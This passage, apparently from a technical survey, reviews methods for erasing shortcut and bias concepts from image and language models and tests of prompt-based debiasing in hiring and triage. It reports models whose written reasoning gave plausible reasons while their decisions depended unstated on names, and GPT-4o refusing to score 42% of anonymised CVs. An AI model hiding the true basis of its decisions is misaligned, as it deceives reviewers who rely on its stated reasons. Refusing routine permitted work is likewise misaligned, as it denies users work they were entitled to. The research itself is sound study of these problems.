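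In October 2026, *Beyond Explanation* proposed obtaining medical concepts from words instead of example images. The method fits a linear map from a clinical image network to BioMedCLIP, a model that places medical images and text in a common space. Each phrase then gives a concept score for the image. An expert changes these scores on held-out images, marks a concept as spurious if changing its score flips predictions without a medical reason, and uses the altered examples to retrain the final classifier. This avoids collecting images of each shortcut, but a shortcut that BioMedCLIP does not represent, such as the trace of one hospital's scanner, would still need example images.

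## What removal damages and what it leaves behind

Removing a concept from a network can also remove valid evidence, or it can leave enough of the concept behind for the network to keep using it. Both problems are more likely when the direction representing the concept is badly fitted, but they can occur even with a perfect fit because concepts overlap inside networks and occur together in data.

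### Two concepts in overlapping directions

In a layer with two neurons, the forbidden concept might have the direction *v* = (1, 0) and a concept the network needs might have the direction *u* = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8. P-ClArC would hold the first neuron constant, which reduces *u* to (0, 0.6) and leaves 36% of its squared length. For a cosine of ρ, the remaining share is 1 − ρ².

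Another linear map removes *v* and keeps *u* whole:

$$P(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_2}{0.6}\,(0.8,\;0.6)$$

This map sends (1, 0) to zero and (0.8, 0.6) to itself. But it also sends (0, 1) to (1.33, 1), which has length 1.67, so it magnifies any noise in the second neuron. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) proved that any linear map that removes one direction and preserves the other must amplify some input by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²).

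| Cosine between the concepts | Needed concept left after orthogonal removal | Smallest amplification if it stays whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.09 |
| 1 or −1 | 0% | impossible |

In the last row, where the cosine is −1, both concepts lie on one line, so a linear map that sends one to zero also sends the other to zero. Networks that have to fit many concepts into few dimensions sometimes learn pairs with a cosine close to −1. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features and looked for pairs with a cosine below −0.9. Two particular features formed such a pair in 13 of 240 runs when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together, though the second setting also made each feature slightly rarer. Mutually exclusive attributes, such as two colours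 of the same object, may therefore be especially hard to separate.

### Erasing with the smallest possible change

If removal has to cost something, one can at least look for the cheapest version. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula for it, which they call least-squares concept erasure:

$$a'=a-W^{-1}QW(a-\bar a)$$

Here *a* is an activation and *ā* is the average activation. The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. After this rescaling, *Q* picks out the direction along which activations with the concept differ on average from those without it. The formula subtracts the component along that direction, and $W^{-1}$ restores the original scale.

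After LEACE removes a concept, the average activation is the same for inputs with and without it. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess exactly when these averages are equal. Among all linear corrections that make them equal, LEACE changes the activations least. To erase parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An earlier method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes its direction, removed 360 and still left enough information for a classifier to partly recover the parts of speech.

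LEACE's guarantee covers linear classifiers and the data used to fit its formula. It doesn't protect other concepts, and the smallest change to the activations is not always the least harmful. When Samanta and colleagues applied LEACE to one of two features with a cosine of −1, the network's error on the other feature rose from 0.020 to 0.044.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) therefore adds a second condition. Its method, SPLINCE, removes the same direction as LEACE but leaves the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. In the rescaled coordinates, LEACE is the orthogonal removal from the two-neuron example and SPLINCE is the slanted map, with the same risk of amplification. SPLINCE has no solution if the activations' covariance with the concept is parallel to their covariance with the task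 label.

One test compared LEACE and SPLINCE on three Llama language models, which had to continue sentences about people in various professions with "he" or "she". "Plumber" suggests a man only by stereotype, while "waiter" does so by definition. In Llama 2 7B, one unit on a stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, and one unit on a factual score multiplied them by 15.71. A factor of 1 would mean no influence. LEACE changed the two factors to 0.85 and 12.14, and SPLINCE changed them to 0.79 and 24.27. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE and 13.43 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE in all three models, but it left that influence above its original level in two of them and below it in the third, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve the behaviour that depends on it.

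Holstege and colleagues also proved that their method, SPLINCE, leads to the same predictions as LEACE if a developer retrains the final linear layer after the erasure without a penalty on large weights. Both methods delete the same direction, and retraining can compensate for any difference in how they change the rest of the representation. SPLINCE can therefore outperform LEACE when the later layers stay frozen or when retraining includes such a penalty. In tests with the penalty, on biographies and toxic comments, its advantage in worst-group accuracy grew as the link between concept and label became stronger.

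### Moving the concepts apart

Sometimes the overlap is in the fitted directions more than in the network. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit the directions of many concepts together and penalise them for pointing the same way:

$$L=L_{\text{fit}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert^2$$

Each row of *C* is one concept direction, so $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosines between all pairs. The penalty is zero when every pair is at right angles. The network itself doesn't change.

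To measure collateral damage, the researchers took a set of face photographs and added a timestamp to 40% of those showing blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. The usual direction for "timestamp" then pointed partly towards "box" and other correlated concepts. Correcting the network with P-ClArC using this direction improved accuracy slightly on photographs with timestamps but lowered it considerably on clean ones. With the disentangled direction, the corrected network did well on both.

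The method assumes that the concepts are at right angles in the network. This is plausible for a timestamp and a box that merely appeared together in the examples. In the two-neuron example, though, the concepts do overlap. The closest direction to *v* at right angles to *u* is (0.6, −0.8). Removing it avoids collateral damage to *u* but leaves a residue of *v*, which becomes (0.64, 0.48) and keeps 64% of its squared length. The method also protects only labelled concepts, and a large α produces directions that are at right angles but no longer represent any concept.

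A developer who controls the original training can reserve a place in the network for the concept. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small autoencoders to compress and reconstruct colours. During training, they pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first hidden dimension. About 83 labels among 96,064 training samples were enough. They then removed red by setting all weights into and out of that dimension to zero.

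Cutting the dimension reserved for red raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.33, the error expected from guessing a colour at random. It also raised the error for cyan, the opposite of red, to 0.34, because cyan had come to use the same dimension. In a second design, training also pushed all samples away from the reserved dimension, and only the pull on the labelled examples brought red back. Cutting the dimension then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left the error for cyan at 0.

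These figures come from the most selective of the best models among 60 runs, and selectivity varied considerably between runs. The colours were also independent of any label. If every example of "grey" in a training set is a large cube, the anchor could just as easily attract "large cube". Fraser and Wielopolski have not yet tried the method on language models, where labels are less clear and information could bypass the reserved dimension through other connections.

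### What a silent output can hide

Suppose a neuron's value is 0 whenever a concept is absent, and is 1 or −1 equally often when the concept is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE removes nothing, but squaring the value reveals the concept perfectly.

Real networks contain a lot of information that linear erasure leaves behind. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to erase attributes such as "smiling" from the activations of four large image networks. They then tested how well classifiers could still detect the attributes. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it (0.5 is chance). On new images, averaged over 85 combinations of attributes, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

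If squaring a neuron recovers the erased concept, the erasure fails as a privacy guarantee. This may matter less for a ban on relying on the concept, since a frozen linear layer right after the erasure cannot square a neuron. If more layers follow, they can recover the remaining information, and further training may teach them to do so. Belrose and colleagues left open whether networks would learn to get around linear erasure by encoding a concept nonlinearly.

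Erasing a concept so that flexible classifiers can't recover it is much harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes this as largely an open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) gradually remove nonlinear traces of the concept while tracking how much useful information is lost. They got a better trade-off between erasure and retained information than earlier methods, especially with more capable models, whose concepts overlapped less. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives guarantees for a different design, in which an encoder makes its output independent of the concept, but a decoder can rebuild the input when given the concept's value. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every possible classifier without destroying other information, unless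 one knows in detail how the data were generated.

A concept can also survive removal in a simpler way. Samanta and colleagues studied autoencoders small enough to trace every contribution, with 16 input features and four hidden numbers. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions. After training the network to reconstruct its input, they froze the first half and trained the second half to keep the output for B near zero. This worked, and that output then detected B barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.505.

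The network computes each output by adding a constant, the bias, to a score and replacing negative results with zero. If B raises the score to 0.4, a bias of −0.1 gives an output of 0.3, but a bias of −0.6 gives 0 whether or not B is present. The score still responds to B, but the zero output hides the response. When Samanta and colleagues restored the one bias they had saved from before the suppression, average AUROC over 100 networks rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

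Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score made the output large again, but it now responded more strongly to A than to B, and its AUROC was 0.159. A developer who checked only whether the output became large again would have mistaken this for recovery.

Because the first half of the network was frozen, B's signal was bound to survive there. When the researchers let that half change too, restoring the bias achieved nothing (0.501), and a linear probe's score on the hidden numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Some trace of B remained, since a more flexible classifier built from decision trees still scored 0.722, compared with 0.931 before the suppression. Adding just a little noise to the hidden numbers reduced that classifier's score to 0.502.

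B's signal faded even when the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs. B was independent of the other features in this experiment, so its signal only interfered with those outputs, and training reduced it. A shortcut, however, predicts the label, so keeping it can help reduce the loss during further training.

A network with four hidden numbers is enough to prove that a concept can be recoverable even when its output is silent. It does not show how often this happens in networks with billions of weights, or how strong the recovery would be. Even small changes to the toy model made a big difference. Restoring the bias reached only 0.658 when the networks had learned their own directions, and 0.538 with one extra layer. The recovery also required a saved copy of the old bias. Samanta and colleagues ran a small test on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and saw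 a tiny rise in probability, but they point out that raising any output's bias would cause this. They do not claim that large language models behave the same way.

### Another shortcut takes over

Completely removing one shortcut can still leave a network wrong for a new reason. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen a network's reliance on another. This is known as the Whac-A-Mole problem, and the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's unsolved problems. A milder case is the concept bottleneck model in which backgrounds returned after retraining.

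The UrbanCars dataset shows city cars and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object next to the car. According to *GRIT* (2025), each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, and both disagree with it in only 20. If a developer bans the background, the object still matches the label 95% of the time, so the network can switch to it with little loss of accuracy.

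*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares several later methods on these data. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in points, from ordinary test images to images where one or both shortcuts point to the wrong class.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| Sebra | 91.9% | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 |
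| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| Peel, with a hand-written list | 97.3% | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

Sebra shows the Whac-A-Mole pattern, reducing reliance on the background but apparently increasing reliance on the object. The evidence for the increase is weak because the object result varied by 8 points between three runs. ShortcutProbe and Peel reduced reliance on both shortcuts, so the pattern is not inevitable. In swap tests, changing the background flipped 22.9% of the standard network's predictions and 1.0% of Peel's.

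In the first row, the standard network loses only 8 to 10 points when one shortcut is misleading, because the other shortcut still supports the correct answer. A developer who tests the shortcuts one at a time would badly underestimate the fault.

In general, a network's reliance on one shortcut seems to reduce its reliance on others. In *MiMu* (2025), networks trained on photographs with both a background shortcut and a weaker watermark shortcut performed between networks trained with either one alone. The watermark had apparently reduced reliance on the background, so removing only the watermark might increase it again. A better method can prevent this, but only for the shortcuts it is given.

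### When valid evidence goes together with the banned concept

A *proxy* is a valid feature that correlates with the banned one. For example, a mention of midwifery in a biography is good evidence that the person is a nurse, and most people who mention it are women. Banning gender does not stop the model from using midwifery, nor should it if the task is to recognise nurses. But predictions that rely on proxies can still differ by gender.

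Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the BERT activations that a classifier used to predict people's professions from short biographies. They measured the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap grew to 0.158, probably because the classifier could give new weights to proxies, features that still correlated with gender within a profession.

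Some of the damage follows from the data, and a better eraser cannot fix it. He et al. demonstrate this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A collapsed lung is visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

Imagine an ideal score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and takes no account of the tube. It averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal, so it forbids this score. One that satisfies LEACE looks like this:

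| | No collapsed lung | Collapsed lung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a tube | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| With a tube | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

If two patients have the same diagnosis but only one has a tube, that patient's score is now 0.77 lower, so the erasure has made the score depend on the attribute whose influence it was supposed to remove.

The effect in the real data was similar. Before the erasure, a linear classifier detected collapsed lungs more easily when a tube was present. Afterwards, it detected them clearly less easily with a tube than without one, and its overall AUROC had dropped from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues proved that when the attribute and the label are correlated, no linear score can at once carry information about the label, have the same average with and without the attribute, and be unaffected by the attribute within each diagnosis. The same conflict arises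 for SPLINCE and for a perfect nonlinear eraser.

A developer can change the goal. The version of LEACE from He and colleagues removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, so scores can still be higher on average for patients with a tube, who really are ill more often. The linear classifier then reached 0.865. The researchers were aiming for privacy, and a small neural network could still detect the tube within each diagnosis about as well as after ordinary LEACE (0.767 compared with 0.771). But their goal also suits a ban on a shortcut better than ordinary LEACE's does, because a model that ignores tubes and diagnoses correctly will still give higher scores on average to patients with tubes.

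Whether a correction is worth the damage it does depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. In the benchmark *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), most methods brought no substantial gain on altered handwritten digits until the shortcut agreed with the label in more than 85% of the relevant training images. At 95%, they typically improved AUROC by 5 to 10 points. Results on chest X-rays were less regular.

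Strong correlations also leave few exceptions to learn from. Only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung. About 100 of these were available for fitting each correction, so the correction's guarantee held only roughly on new images. If a dataset has no exceptions, as in Color-MNIST, the developer would have to collect or construct some.

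## Telling a language model in words to ignore an attribute

The corrections so far act on a network's training data, training objective or internals. With a language model, a much easier option is to write the ban into the *prompt*, the text the model receives. An instruction such as "Ignore the applicant's race and gender" takes seconds to write and requires no labels, masks or access to the network's weights.

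Researchers have mostly tested such instructions on race and gender in decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview. These attributes suit the swap test because changing a name and a pronoun changes the apparent race or gender without changing the qualifications. They should also be a fairly easy case, since the companies that build language models have already worked on them.

### Simple tests and realistic ones

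Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide whether to interview candidates based on real CVs from information technology workers. Newer models have replaced these eight since the study appeared in June 2025. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to several paragraphs on fairness. One instruction explicitly prohibited both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

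When the prompt contained little detail about the job, the instructions seemed to work. Black and White versions of the same CV had nearly equal interview rates, as did female and male versions. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from the company's careers page. With text from Meta's page, the racial gap for the model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap was about 12 points.

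All these gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages in Meta's text that praise diversity, which were one possible cause, left gaps of similar size.

Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A developer who tests an instruction with one prompt therefore learns little about how it will work with another.

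Context can also make a model rely more on an attribute. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job advertisements given to six models. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that stressed cooperation partly reversed this effect.

### Reasons that leave out the attribute

Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal a violation. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it in settings where the decisions showed a clear gap, but they found no mention of race or gender.

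In one of the study's settings, Claude 4 Sonnet, which has training in longer reasoning, accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision depended on the name and pronoun, but this never appeared in the model's reasoning. One of these CVs described an engineer with a military background, which the model listed as a possible concern under both names. It called the skills transferable and accepted the candidate when the name was Tamika Williams, but cited the background as a reason for rejection when the name was Todd Baker.

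Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. Written reasons therefore have the same weakness as heat maps, and the swap test is again the better check.

### Equal treatment and true blindness

A ban can also fail in a way that comparisons between groups don't show. Suppose a model leans slightly towards approving one loan and slightly towards refusing another when it doesn't know the applicant's gender. If it is then told the gender and instructed to ignore it, and it approves both loans for men and women alike, the gap between the groups is zero. But its answers still differ from those it would give without the information.

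Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured this difference. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, each in versions for two genders and four racial groups and in one version that left out race and gender. For every prompt they recorded the log odds of "yes", the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". The table shows how far, on average, the log odds were from those for the version without race and gender.

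| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 means that the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 3.8. Every instruction increased the distance, although most reduced the average differences between groups. For the last row, the researchers added a correctly rewritten version to the conversation but left the original in. The differences between groups were no longer significant, yet the answers were further from the blind ones than with no instruction.

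Part of the distance was a general shift in how often the models leaned towards "yes". Such a shift changes decisions for no good reason, though it is not discrimination if it affects everyone equally. Some individual biases also reversed. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender.

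### A fairness instruction in emergency triage

A medical example is less encouraging. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, on a five-level scale. They used real hospital records and invented names to build 9,346 pairs of short descriptions that differed only in the patient's name and gender. The fairness instruction was to use only clinical signs of severity and not let demographics influence the rating. The table shows the share of pairs in which the rating changed.

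| Model | No correction | Fairness instruction | Name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% |

The instruction reduced an imbalance in Gemini's ratings. Without it, changes that rated the woman as less urgent were 1.34 times as common as changes that rated the man as less urgent. With it, the ratio fell to 1.10, and agreement with the hospital's own ratings did not fall. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. For Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, the share of changed ratings rose to more than a third.

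Young and Matthews conclude that the instruction made those two models more sensitive to gender, but it may only have made Mistral's answers less stable. In the last column, name, age and gender are gone and the pronouns are neutral, so the two descriptions in a pair should be identical and any remaining changes should be random. Mistral's 12.7% without a correction may therefore have had nothing to do with gender. Sending identical descriptions twice with the fairness instruction would settle this, but the researchers ran a repeat test only on Gemini, where 2 of 499 ratings changed. The evidence of DeepSeek's bias against women is more convincing because random changes should go equally in both directions, and its ratio fell to 1.00 when the researchers removed the identifying details.

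Whatever the cause, a hospital could not accept an instruction that makes a third of ratings differ between equivalent patients. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help either. It reduced all five models' agreement with the hospital's ratings, and Gemini placed 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

### Withholding the attribute

Removing an attribute from the text is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it, provided nothing else in the text reveals it. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared the two corrections in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored Japanese CVs from 1 to 10. The same CV scored 0.16 points higher on average with a female name. Telling the models to disregard name and gender did not significantly change this gap, but removing the name nearly eliminated it.

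Removing the name was bound to work in this test, because the versions differed only in the name. But GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the CVs in which a placeholder had replaced the name.

Real CVs contain many other clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, hobbies and volunteer work typical of different groups in Singapore to anonymised CVs. Language models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details, and they favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and White men. The wording of neutral facts can also be a clue. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found wording associated with gender in German CVs written by every family of language models it examined.

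Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding membership of a college alumni network to CVs without names. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard University in Washington and Morehouse College in Atlanta, with two colleges of roughly similar standing in the same cities that have mostly White students, Georgetown and Emory. With Meta's text in the prompt, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, even though the prompt contained anti-bias instructions. This test alone can't prove that the models inferred race, because a candidate's college can indicate more than race.

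These clues are proxies, and deleting all of them would also remove valid evidence, since a college or a language can matter for a job. In the triage study, removing age along with name and gender lowered all five models' agreement with the hospital's ratings, with the largest drop for Nemotron.

Christian and Mazor propose a way to withhold information in the middle of a conversation. They give the model a tool that sends a question to a fresh copy of itself, which sees nothing of the conversation. The model is supposed to:

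1. rewrite the question without race and gender;
2. send it to the copy;
3. base its final answer on the copy's reply.

When the researchers supplied correctly rewritten questions, both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the blind answers than with no correction, and no significant differences between groups remained. The models were less dependable when they had to do the whole procedure themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, they used the tool in only 24% to 30% of cases. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its rewritten questions, and Qwen in more than three quarters.

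The method also requires extra computation, and a model can override its copy's answer. This happened more often in a second experiment on personal disputes, particularly when the copy's answer had gone against the user. But a reviewer can see both answers and notice when they disagree, which is harder with ordinary written reasoning.

### Shifting activations to the midpoint

If a CV has to keep its clues, a developer can try to remove their effect inside the model. Karvonen and Marks used *affine concept editing*, which moves every activation to a neutral position between two groups. For race, they applied these steps in every layer:

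1. Run texts about White and Black people through the model, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages $\bar a_+$ and $\bar a_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each neuron's difference by its standard deviation σ, so that neurons with large values don't dominate. Then scale the result to length 1:

$$u=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},\qquad d=\frac{\bar a_+-\bar a_-}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

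3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

$$b=\tfrac12\,(\bar a_+\cdot u+\bar a_-\cdot u)$$

4. While the model is in use, shift each activation *a* to that midpoint:

$$a'=a-(a\cdot u-b)\,u$$

The small constant ϵ prevents division by zero. Suppose the group averages lie at 5 and 3 along *u*, so the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 3.2 moves up by 0.8, so both end at 4. Their components at right angles to *u* stay the same. The researchers did the same for gender.

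This is essentially the P-ClArC correction for image networks, but its target is the midpoint because neither group counts as "without" the concept. Setting the component along *u* to zero worked for some models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Unlike LEACE, this method doesn't guarantee equal group averages. Dividing by the standard deviations tilts *u* away from the difference between the averages, so the part of that difference perpendicular to *u* can remain.

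The researchers found the directions using artificial texts about loans, jobs and similar decisions, then tested the correction on the real CVs. It worked well, with gaps typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the test with the colleges. The college result also supports the idea that the models had inferred race from the college, since the correction came from texts that identified race in other ways.

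The edit requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to four models with public weights. The table shows its effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on the average interview rate in the realistic tests.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
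| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small for three models and noticeable for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting the bias, but this seems insufficient to explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. If two equally large groups are 12 points apart and both move to a rate in between, the average changes by at most 6 points, but Gemma-3 12B's average rose by 13.5 points. The edit probably made the model more lenient in general, and an employer would have to check for this separately.

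### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

An edit that removes all gender information from a model could stop it from recognising that "Emily" is usually a woman's name, which it may need to know for translation. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether an edit can remove gender stereotypes while keeping this knowledge.

Shan and Mueller used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what an individual feature responds to. In the language model Gemma-2-9B, they switched off up to 100 features per layer, choosing either those that contributed most to the model's answer (the attribution method) or those that were most active when a particular group was involved (the correlation method).

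The model had to assign a gender or race to names and to occupations. The association is real for names, but for occupations the researchers counted any departure from equal shares as bias. Switching off attribution features found in the name tasks reduced gender bias by 6.1% and race bias by 34.2%. Accuracy on names rose by 0.8% for gender and fell by 2.1% for race. Stereotypes and knowledge are therefore at least partly separable in this model, though nearly all of the gender bias remained.

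Switching off a different set of features, only those that both methods had selected, raised race bias by more than 95% in some tests.

In the education task, the model had to name the education level for each occupation, and Shan and Mueller compared its answers with US labour statistics. Switching off correlation features reduced bias by about 31%, but switching off attribution features increased it by 75.5%. Without the attribution features, the model answered "bachelor's degree" for many occupations regardless of what they require, including counsellors, for which it had mostly answered "master's degree" before. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse". The features had apparently carried information about particular occupations, and without it the model fell back on a common answer.

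Education is partly valid evidence about an occupation, so the aim was not to remove it completely. A method that works for one attribute needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

### Biases that survive further training

Retraining could in principle remove a bias at its source, but the evidence from language models is mixed, partly because the training studied usually had other aims.

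In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and the models had to say which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", once from the model's raw word probabilities and once by prompting it with a question. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models, so the occupations that leaned male before prompting still did so afterwards.

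A debiasing instruction lowered Llama 3 8B's average bias only from 27.8 to 25.8 points. A method that first replaces the key words with neutral placeholders reduced it to 5.7. But no prompting method worked consistently across models.

Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, also left the pattern almost unchanged. In Mistral 7B, the average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points, and the patterns before and after had a correlation of 0.99. Correlation doesn't measure the size of a bias, so it would still be 1 if every occupation's bias were halved.

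Training has clearly changed how newer generations of models treat applicants' names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of job applications that differed only in the name, with no anti-bias instruction. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

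Gao and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training caused the change, but they tested only finished models and could not isolate the cause. Their prompts were also fairly bare, like the simple tests in which Karvonen and Marks had found small gaps, so GPT-5.4-mini might do worse with a company's culture page in the prompt. None of these studies fine-tuned a model to ignore race or gender and then repeated the realistic tests, and none covered the leading models of late 2026.

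### Choosing a correction and testing it

The four corrections need different kinds of access, which often decides the matter before their effectiveness does.

| Correction | What the developer needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model | Control of the prompt | The bias returns in a new context |
| Withhold the attribute | Control of the input text | Other details reveal it, or valid evidence is lost |
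| Edit activations | Access to the model's internals | Decisions change for everyone |
| Retrain | Access to the weights, suitable data and computing power | The bias survives or reverses |

If a commercial model is available only as an online service, a developer can usually only tell it to ignore the attribute or withhold the attribute from it. Withholding is better when the attribute appears in a few known places, such as a name field. If the weights are open, editing activations is the correction best supported by realistic hiring tests. Developers can also combine corrections, as Karvonen and Marks did when they left the anti-bias instructions in the prompt while testing their edit.

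Audits that force a model to choose between two CVs can mislead. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that, across 41,717 such comparisons, the format and order of the options produced a large apparent gap that didn't reflect real bias. A simple precaution is to show each pair in both orders and allow ties.

A developer should also test more than one kind of decision, because a correction tuned to equalise interview rates could leave a gap in salary estimates unchanged, or widen it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) reported salary estimates from five older models for 2,484 CVs. Every model gave the male version a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%, although studies of interview decisions had mostly found that recent models favour women. Some of the salary gap came from descriptive words the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and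 "empathetic" for women. When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter.
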